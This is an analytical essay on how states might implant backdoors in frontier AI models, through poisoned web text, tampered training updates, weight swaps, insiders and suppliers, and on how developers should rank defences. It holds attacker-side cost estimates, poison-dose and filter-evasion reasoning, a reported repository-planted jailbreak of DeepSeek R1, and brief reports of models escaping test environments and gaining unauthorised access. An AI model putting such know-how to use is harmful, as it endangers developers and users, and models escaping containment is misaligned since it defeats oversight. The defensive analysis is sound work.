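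A slant like this has no trigger, so anyone can find it by asking enough political questions. For that reason, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes it as the least worrying way to subvert a model. The report adds that a slant is harder to remove than to find, because developers struggle to trace it to particular documents.

A different state might want a trigger that works in some widely used model, no matter which. Poisoned pages suit this aim too, as long as the payload is simple. In what may be a real case, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and Banerjee and Aarne report that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it a way for users to bypass its safety rules.

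If that is right, one person has already done what this aim requires. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which covers evidence up to early August 2026, found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. Both could be true if nobody has traced R1's behaviour to its training data. A model may also drop its rules in response to an instruction it never saw in training.

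The third aim is to plant a precise behaviour in one developer's next model, such as adding a hidden flaw to code only when the model works on a particular ministry's software. Poisoning pages suits this aim poorly, because the state can't choose which developer collects them or check what the model has learned until after its release. Altering updates suits it better, but so do several other attacks from inside the developer's systems, and some of those look easier.

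### The case for poisoned text

A state can poison pretraining data by publishing web pages, without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne name two deterrents to attacking American AI companies. A state that gets caught faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation, and even a rich intelligence service has a limited stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) and may not want to use one on a lesser target. Publishing poisoned pages requires no zero-days and carries much less risk of retaliation. The state can publish through contractors and, if somebody finds the pages, dismiss them as spam or a prank.

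A state that poisons pretraining data can also keep trying, and can make up for strict filters by publishing more poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text from a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. If 250 documents getting past the filter are enough even at that scale, the attacker needs to supply less than 0.0003 per cent of the corpus.

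Poisoned pages might also defeat a check that would work against altered updates. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which discusses models that covertly serve a particular person or government, argues that one attacker is unlikely to get inside every leading developer, so a customer could have models from several companies check one another's work. That would be a good defence against a backdoor in one company's model. But several developers may collect the same poisoned pages, and if two of their models learn the same backdoor, neither can be relied on to check the other's work.

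The main weakness of poisoning pretraining data is that the attacker can't control what happens to the text after publishing it, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call it a "spray and pray" operation. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects an outsider with so little visibility to manage only basic backdoors. These limits are a serious problem for a state that wants a precise behaviour in a particular model, but they matter little if it wants a slant or a simple trigger in some model.

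A state could gain some control by combining espionage with publishing poisoned data. *AI Integrity* opens with a fictional attack in 2028, in which Chinese operatives break into a developer, learn how its data filters work and then fill public code repositories with poisoned material that will pass them. This loses the advantage of not having to break in, but the intruders only have to read some files and leave, which is much easier than altering exchanged updates during training. The poison still arrives through public websites, so an investigator who found it might not suspect a break-in.

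### The case for altered updates

Altering updates lets a state choose which developer to target. The backdoor goes into that developer's model and stays out of the state's own models, unless the state's companies later build on the compromised model. The altered updates also bypass the crawler, the text extraction and every data filter.

The state could also act late in training, when a backdoor has the best chance of lasting. An attacker who poisons a web page can't choose the timing, because the developer decides when the model sees the page. But *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that developers keep training their models after release, so an attacker can't count on any stage being the last.

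A state can alter updates only if the developer is training across several sites while the state has access. If the links between sites are encrypted, the state also has to break into an endpoint, where other attacks may offer the same advantages. For instance, adding text to the developer's stored corpus also affects only one company, and it avoids the filters if the intruder adds the text after they have run. Most of the case for altering updates therefore applies to any attack from inside the developer's systems.

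### Many cheap attempts or one expensive one

An illustrative calculation shows how much the choice depends on the aim. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose a working backdoor is worth $1 billion to a state. The state can run 20 poisoning campaigns at $500,000 each, and each has a 2 per cent chance of success. Alternatively, it can spend $100 million on one operation to alter updates, with a 25 per cent chance. That budget is between the ones RAND gives for a leading state's standard and top-priority operations. If the campaigns succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

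1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 0.332

The expected value is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost. In millions of dollars:

- Poisoned text: 0.332 × 1,000 − 10 ≈ 322
- Altered updates: 0.25 × 1,000 − 100 = 150

Poisoned text is worth more than twice as much, although any single campaign will almost certainly fail.

This ranking assumes that a backdoor in any model is worth the full $1 billion. If the state instead wants one developer's model and only a tenth of successful campaigns reach it, each campaign has a 0.2 per cent chance of achieving the aim, all 20 together have a 3.9 per cent chance, and the expected value falls to about $29 million. Altering updates becomes the better choice when fewer than about 43 per cent of successful campaigns reach a model the state wants.

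Repeated attempts also help less if they tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that developers' filters and post-training let this kind of poison work at all, and that each campaign has a 20 per cent chance if they do. A single campaign still has a 2 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one of the 20 works is now

0.1 × (1 − 0.8^20) ≈ 0.099

The expected value is about $89 million, so altering updates is again the better choice, even if the state would accept a backdoor in any model. This version may be more realistic, since a state would probably write all its poison in similar ways and most developers use similar filters.

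A state that fears discovery has more reason to poison pretraining text. If altering updates also carried a 30 per cent chance of retaliation costing $500 million, the expected loss would be $150 million, which would cancel the operation's expected value.

### What else an intruder could do

The 25 per cent chance for altering updates combines two steps, for example a 50 per cent chance of reaching an endpoint and then a 50 per cent chance of making the false updates work. If another use of the same access would work 80 per cent of the time, its overall chance of success would be 40 per cent, and its expected value would be $300 million for the same budget. Altering updates therefore makes sense only when the intruder can't do anything more dependable from that position, for instance on a router that only carries traffic.

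Stealing the weights may be more useful to a state than planting a backdoor. The state can use the model's abilities immediately, and it doesn't need a backdoor to survive post-training. It can also search the stolen copy for inputs that make the model ignore its safety rules, then try them on the version customers use. Such inputs might achieve part of what a backdoor would without any change to the original model, but they wouldn't help a state that wants the model to misbehave in a way it never learned.

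An intruder who wants a specific implant could add poisoned documents to the stored training data. Researchers have already shown that training on poisoned text can give a model a backdoor, so this method involves less guesswork than sending false updates. The intruder could also see how much clean data the developer uses and adjust the amount of poison to match. The documents would remain as evidence unless the intruder removed them after training.

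Analysts disagree about tampering with stored weights. Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes a low priority because they expect developers to notice them. Their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, damage the model, and the developer can detect this by comparing the model's performance with that of earlier saved copies. But an attacker planting a backdoor would try to avoid such damage. In a later Microsoft experiment, editing fewer than ten neurons lowered one model's score on a test of agent tasks by only a few points.

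Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that frontier developers don't yet reliably prevent swaps. If so, a swap is probably the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into use, and the attacker doesn't need to poison any data.

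In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee had been more sceptical. He thought that interfering with the storage or deployment systems would be difficult and likely to be caught, and that an insider would do better to add an impressive new ability to the backdoored model and persuade colleagues to release it.

How easy a swap would be depends on how carefully each company checks the model it serves, which outsiders can't see. A developer can detect a swap by comparing the model in use with a signed fingerprint of the approved one. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this check is much harder during training, because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed version for comparison. An intruder might therefore do better to tamper with the model before training ends.

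### Insiders

A recruited employee could make most of these attacks easier. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that their security can't yet stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at frontier companies by the time AI can do AI research on its own. No public case shows a state using an insider to plant a backdoor.

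Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely, partly because the threat of prison deters employees. But a state that recruits an employee doesn't share that risk, and it can offer money or put pressure on the employee's relatives. The employee may not even have to touch the model. Telling the state how the company filters its data and tests its models would make poisoned web pages much more likely to work.

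An insider with access to unreleased models could also test the trigger on them and report the results, so a state that publishes poisoned pages could correct its mistakes before the next training run. This may be a more realistic use of an insider than asking one person to alter a frontier model unnoticed.

### Post-training data and outside suppliers

A state could also poison the data or models that a company uses after pretraining. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft explained in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* reports on tests of three ways to attack the agent supply chain. One was to pair an innocent-looking trigger with a malicious action in the fine-tuning data. An attacker could contribute such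 examples to an open dataset that developers trust.

Post-training data suits an attacker because the datasets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus and less training follows to weaken a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers, expecting attacks to come from the public web, vet this data less strictly. They cite the Phantom Transfer experiment, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given a description of how the attack worked and what the backdoor did.

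Post-training data is hard to reach because frontier developers get most of it from private sources. A state would usually need an insider or a way into a supplier. Developers buy some of this data from outside companies, and one of these might be easier to infiltrate than the developer itself. For the third aim, such a supplier could be a better target than the web or the links between training sites, especially if it serves only a few customers.

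Poisoned checkpoints mainly endanger organisations that build on someone else's model, since frontier developers normally pretrain their own. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, says no single organisation can fully vet the public data and outside models that AI development relies on. A state whose target is a ministry that adapts an open model may not need to attack a frontier developer.

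### Published views on what states prefer

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, ahead of insiders and terrorist groups, and rank poisoned pretraining and post-training data as the main methods. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also names hostile states among those a secretly loyal model might serve. It reports that researchers can already train such loyalties into open models so that behavioural tests alone don't detect them. But those researchers controlled the training, so their results are little evidence of what a state could achieve from outside.

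None of these analyses lists altered updates among the main threats. This is only weak evidence that states would ignore that route, because multi-site training is fairly new and most of the analyses address other questions. Banerjee also wrote or co-wrote more than one of the analyses, so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent opinions.

Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* examines how a hidden rule could make many agents cause damage at once. He calls this scenario "Order 66", after the *Star Wars* command that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders. The rule might be in a model's weights, but an attacker could also put it in an agent's stored memory, an extension or a settings file after the model's release. Matsuoka thinks rules planted after release may be easier both to insert and to remove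 than rules in the weights. He deliberately sets aside national origin and doesn't rank what states prefer.

He also observes that ordinary malware in a model's software package is easier to make reliable than a learned backdoor. Neither malware nor a planted settings file is an implant in the sense used here, because the model hasn't learned anything. But a state that only wants to run a command on a programmer's computer may not care about the difference.

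One of Matsuoka's examples is an attack on Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025. The attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to put a destructive instruction into an official release of the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. The attack failed only because of a syntax error. The attacker reached users through the extension's normal update channel, without influencing any model's training.

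Analysts also disagree about timing. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that an attacker would wait until AI systems can pass a hidden loyalty on to their successors. Before then, the attacker would have to plant it again in each new model and risk discovery every time. This argument is reasonable for an expensive operation with an insider, but it applies less to poisoning pages, which is cheap to repeat and may take many months to affect a model. A backdoor that runs a command could also be useful to a spy long before AI can conduct its own research.

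Views also differ on whether states are already trying to influence AI models. Waight and colleagues believe the influence they measured has so far been indirect and unintentional, but warn that states might exploit it. Tech Policy Press' *Language models trained on state media sources launder propaganda* quotes McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, who says state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media "often with the primary purpose of infecting the AI models". Both views can be true, because a government can run its domestic newspapers for its own citizens while a contractor builds websites for chatbots. Neither view is evidence that a state has tried to plant a backdoor.

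The public record may also make states seem to favour poisoning pretraining data more than they do. Banerjee notes that few successful sabotage operations are known, perhaps because victims keep quiet and attackers have no reason to reveal them. Anyone can count propaganda pages, but if a state had altered a model from inside a company, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the company found out and chose to tell them.

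## Where frontier developers should spend security effort

Most published security advice for frontier developers is about theft. Copying a model's weights violates their confidentiality, whereas planting a backdoor violates the model's integrity, because it involves tampering with the model. Some defences protect both, but a developer whose models are hard to steal can still have models that are easy to tamper with.

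### Guidance on theft and guidance on tampering

The usual measure of security is the five-level scale from RAND's 2024 study of weight theft. According to the talk *Security*, Security Level 1 (SL1) keeps out amateurs, SL3 guards against criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. The study covers 38 distinct kinds of attack and aims to protect weights from theft and misuse, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains. The follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes 44 ways to obtain research secrets and proposes five more levels, but it is also about disclosure.

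*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, proposes a national programme to bring American AI up to the top security level, SL5. How well that would protect against implanted backdoors depends on what SL5 includes.

The most detailed answer so far, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers tampering. It makes integrity an explicit goal alongside confidentiality and availability, and it lists training inputs among the things to protect because someone could poison them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote this preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier labs. The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

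The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues builds on a US government catalogue of security controls. For data in transit, the catalogue lets an organisation choose whether its cryptography must prevent disclosure, detect changes or do both. The draft requires both, so encryption that kept updates secret but couldn't detect changes would not meet it.

Other parts of the draft help only against theft. It puts the most valuable models in sealed "Weight Enclaves" and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them, so that stealing a model would take impossibly long. That limit doesn't stop tampering, which sends data in and needs far less of it. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes. In a typical model of that size, each neuron has about 12,000 weights, so rewriting ten neurons, roughly what Microsoft's researchers needed for their backdoor, means changing about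 250 kilobytes.

Government guidance focuses more on data. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK advised organisations securing AI data to record where it comes from and to use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. These measures reveal whether anyone altered a document after the developer collected it, but not whether it was already poisoned on the web. NIST's taxonomy of attacks covers both poisoned data and altered updates, and lists violating integrity as a possible goal of an attacker, but it doesn't explain how a developer should divide a budget.

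Protection against tampering has to be in place before training starts, and the draft standard also leaves open whether it would be. The standard applies to models that pass a capability threshold set by the developer, and the task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That could work for theft, since a model isn't worth much to a thief until it is capable. But a developer that waited for the finished model's test results would already have run pretraining under weaker protection, and any implant would be in the weights.

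### What developers say they do

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published a lot about security, mostly in response to their own models escaping test environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards in three stages: research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, monitors everything its frontier research models do and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

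These safeguards are meant to protect against the model's own behaviour, but several would also help against a planted backdoor. A monitor can catch a dangerous command whether or not the model learned it from a poisoned page. A model that trains offline can learn only from material the developer has stored, which investigators can search later. The article's account of the safeguards doesn't mention where pretraining text comes from or the links between training sites.

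OpenAI has also used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The findings, reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A human intruder in a virtual machine could use the same kind of escape to reach the server underneath, so this testing has some value for endpoints too.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A backdoor planted through web text would already be in the model by then. A natural extension would be to ask for similar documentation before pretraining, with evidence about the data and the training network.

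*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. None specifically addresses data provenance or training links, but auditors could examine both. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has promised them access like an employee's. Amodei also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Delaying pretraining helps protect integrity because several of the measures below cannot be added afterwards.

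The incidents are a warning about configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its models' unauthorised access to real systems partly to a failure of operational security. Three of the incidents began with a misconfigured environment at an outside supplier. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's pause in September also followed a configuration error, which a research model had exploited. Nobody planted an implant in these cases, but well-funded companies evidently make configuration mistakes, and an unencrypted backup link is a mistake of the same kind.

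### Links: a small job that ends

A developer that trains across sites should first make sure that every link carrying updates has authenticated encryption. Tampering on a cable is probably not the most likely attack, but preventing it is cheap, and encryption adds little overhead on long links. The work is also finite, because the company has a known number of links and engineers can test each one. They can send an altered frame and confirm that the receiver discards it, then interrupt the key exchange and confirm that traffic stops instead of continuing unencrypted.

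The list should include fibre between buildings on the same campus. The draft standard requires hardened conduits with alarms for any Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even when the traffic is encrypted.

After that, each improvement costs more and achieves less. Thiergart and colleagues ask for two encryption devices in a row on every connection between facilities, from different manufacturers, so that a hidden flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The tampering with Juniper's firewalls shows why an organization targeted by a state might want this. But a second device adds a point of failure. Encryptors should block all traffic when they break, so a fault can leave whole sites idle, and the task force hasn't settled how to provide backups.

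Even with two devices, Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a long-distance link can withstand attacks by a leading state. Their draft therefore forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves and requires staff to carry large transfers on encrypted storage devices. They acknowledge that this might rule out training across distant sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery. A 100-day run would then have 100 exchanges, whereas in 100,000 steps of Decoupled DiLoCo, each site sends every fragment of the model about 4,200 times.

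That rule makes more sense against theft than against tampering. A spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later if the key leaks or the cipher fails. An attacker who wants to change an update has to defeat the encryption during training. A developer worried mainly about backdoors can therefore accept a well-encrypted long-distance link more readily than one worried about theft of the weights.

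### Endpoints: expensive, but useful against theft too

Hardening the machines that hold unencrypted updates costs much more. The draft standard would allow only signed software in a Weight Enclave, ban interactive coding there and require two authorised people for sensitive operations on weights. AI chips would have to verify one another's identity and software before exchanging data. Current chips don't meet the full requirements. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, memory isolation depends on the host computer's processor, and manufacturers' security models exclude physical attacks. New protections take years to design into a chip, so a developer has to ask for them long before buying the chips.

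Developers already have a strong reason to pay for much of this security, because an intruder who can alter updates could also steal the weights. Measures that help only against tampering are more likely to be neglected, since a company that plans its security around theft could easily leave them out. These measures include recomputing a random sample of training steps on separate machines, signing fingerprints of every saved copy of the model, and keeping logs that an intruder in the training network can't edit. They cost little compared with a secure building.

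Signing training software doesn't prevent data poisoning. Approved software will train on a poisoned document just as it would on a clean one, so a developer must also control who can add text to the stored corpus after filtering. Requiring two people to approve each change would be valuable there, and for any replacement of the model that customers use.

### Data: cheap records and endless filtering

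Provenance records cost little to store. A 32-byte fingerprint for each of 10 billion documents takes 320 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive, and adding each document's web address and collection date brings the total to perhaps 2 terabytes. The documents themselves take more space, but developers need to keep them for training anyway. If a developer later learns of a trigger, it can use the records to find the poisoned pages, though the records won't stop an attack. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the records once the web has changed.

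Filtering has no such end point. Under the draft standard, developers would hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people would review whatever the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and they ask developers to fund research on better methods. They would also have developers record which version of the detector checked each piece of data, so that staff can rescan it when the detector improves.

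Even an accurate filter might flag 10 million documents in a web-scale dataset, and one person reviewing them at a minute each would need about 83 years of full-time work. The standard allows reviewers to read a sample instead, but if 250 of the 10 million documents were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one of them.

Post-training data is a better place for careful reading. One person could review 100,000 examples at the same speed in about ten months. The reader could still miss poisoned examples that look innocent, as an AI judge did in the Phantom Transfer experiment. The developer therefore also needs to know who produced the examples and how well that supplier protects its systems.

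Developers can also look for particular kinds of harm. Hu and colleagues point out that poison written as ordinary prose has no conversation format for a filter to detect. But their payload always used the same web address, and each poisoned document had to mention it. Counting download commands that point to unfamiliar addresses would probably expose half a million such documents, though a few hundred would be harder to notice.

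### Checks that cover both routes

Checks on the finished model and its actions are worth the effort because they apply regardless of how a backdoor was planted. Network rules and sandboxes also protect against malicious instructions on web pages, so developers would want them even without the threat of poisoning. Scanning for triggers takes little compute compared with training, but it is unproven against backdoors planted in pretraining.

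The main weakness of controls on agents is that they don't cover every deployment. A developer can restrict the agents it runs itself, but a customer who connects the model to other software decides what that software may do. Within the company, these controls probably matter most in systems where models write training software or select data, because a backdoored model there could affect the next model too.

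### Comparing the next dollar

An example with invented figures shows how to rank the measures. Suppose a developer faces an 8 per cent chance of serious harm from a backdoor, with 4 percentage points from poisoned text, 1 from tampering on a link and 3 from attacks through endpoints. Encrypting the links removes 90 per cent of the link risk, better filtering removes 25 per cent of the risk from poisoned text, and hardening the endpoints removes 50 per cent of the endpoint risk. Controls on agents prevent 30 per cent of the harm from all three sources.

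| Measure | Cost | Risk removed (percentage points) | Risk removed per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting links | $5 million | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Controls on agents | $20 million | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Better data filtering | $20 million | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hardening endpoints | $100 million | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Developers should fix the links first because doing so is cheap, even though links carry the smallest risk. That leaves only 0.1 points of link risk, so further spending there can achieve almost nothing, and most of the money should go elsewhere.

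Endpoint hardening ranks last only because the table excludes theft. If hardening also cuts the risk of an equally harmful theft by 10 points, its total benefit rises to 11.5 points, or 1.15 points per $10 million, which is well ahead of filtering and almost level with controls on agents.

### Data first or infrastructure first

The main disagreement is over how to spend the money left after these cheaper steps. The case for spending it on data starts with the published evidence. Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from poisoned text to a working agent, and nobody has published a comparable test of altered updates between training sites. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned pretraining and post-training data as the main threats. Encryption and hardening also can't block poisoned text in a page the developer chooses to download.

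People who would put infrastructure first, as proposals for SL5 largely do, can reply that spending more on filters may achieve very little. Thiergart and colleagues already consider the best filters inadequate against a skilled attacker. An intruder on the right server can also add documents after the filters have run, so filtering depends on the security of the servers. The precise attacks that a state would value most, such as a hidden flaw in code for one ministry, are more likely to come from inside.

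Supporters of data security have two good answers. First, developers will fund much of the infrastructure security anyway because they fear theft, so additional money does more good when spent on data security. Second, filters may not have to be nearly perfect against the payloads that matter most. If a harmful agent backdoor needs 500,000 documents in the corpus and a filter catches 90 per cent, 5 million documents must reach the filter. The attacker would have to publish even more, because crawlers would miss many of them, and 5 million is already more than the Pravda network published in a year.

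The best reply from the infrastructure side is that 500,000 documents may be far too high an estimate. With only about 2,500 documents, the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained occasionally produced the payload in response to the rare trigger. At the full dose, the ordinary trigger worked far better than the rare one. If 2,500 documents were enough for a dependable backdoor with the ordinary trigger, an attacker facing the same filter would need 25,000, which a state could easily produce.

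This is a factual question that would cost little to answer. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so pretraining a 4-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. A current AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 1,700 hours, which would cost around $5,000 at $3 an hour. Sixty runs would cost about $300,000 before post-training, far less than either side wants to spend on defences. Attackers could also use the results to work out how much poison they need, so developers might share the results only privately.

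Until someone answers that question, it seems sensible to base most of the endpoint security budget on the risk of theft, and to spend most of the money for defending against implanted backdoors on post-training data, filters for specific harmful payloads, and controls on agents. Very strict filtering of the whole web corpus is harder to justify, because a state that needs only a few hundred poisoned documents to get through can publish more of them.

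### One site, rented links or outside participants

A developer that trains at one site has no long-distance links to protect. It still has to check the fibre between buildings and the servers that combine updates, but it can put most of its effort into data, endpoints and the finished model. Training at one site also avoids the conflict between long-distance exchange and the draft standard's rules for Weight Enclaves.

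Encryption is even more urgent for a developer that rents its links, because the provider's default may leave traffic readable. Microsoft's service doesn't encrypt private ExpressRoute connections by default, but Microsoft describes two ways to protect them. Customers with the Direct version can use MACsec between their own routers and Microsoft's, though the protection ends at Microsoft's router. Others can run an encrypted tunnel over the connection, but Microsoft warns that longer tunnels have less bandwidth, which would be a problem for conventional training. Encrypting traffic from server to server keeps the keys with the developer.

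Security priorities change again if the developer also rents the servers, because the provider's staff can then reach the endpoints. Encryption that ends on a machine they control can't keep them out. The developer would need chips that block access from the host computer, and current chips do this only partly. Until better ones are available, contract terms, inspections and recomputing a sample of training steps on machines elsewhere matter more.

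Security priorities change most when outside participants help train the model. Authenticated encryption proves which participant sent an update, but not that the participant computed it honestly. The first priority should therefore be to recompute samples of their work, which requires participants to hand over the text they used. If privacy or contracts prevent that, the developer has to rely on limiting the size of updates, combining them with rules that tolerate false ones, and testing each participant's model. It should also limit how much of the training any one participant does. If every participant holds a full copy of the model, hardening the developer's own servers does much less to prevent theft, so protection against tampering has to justify more of the cost.
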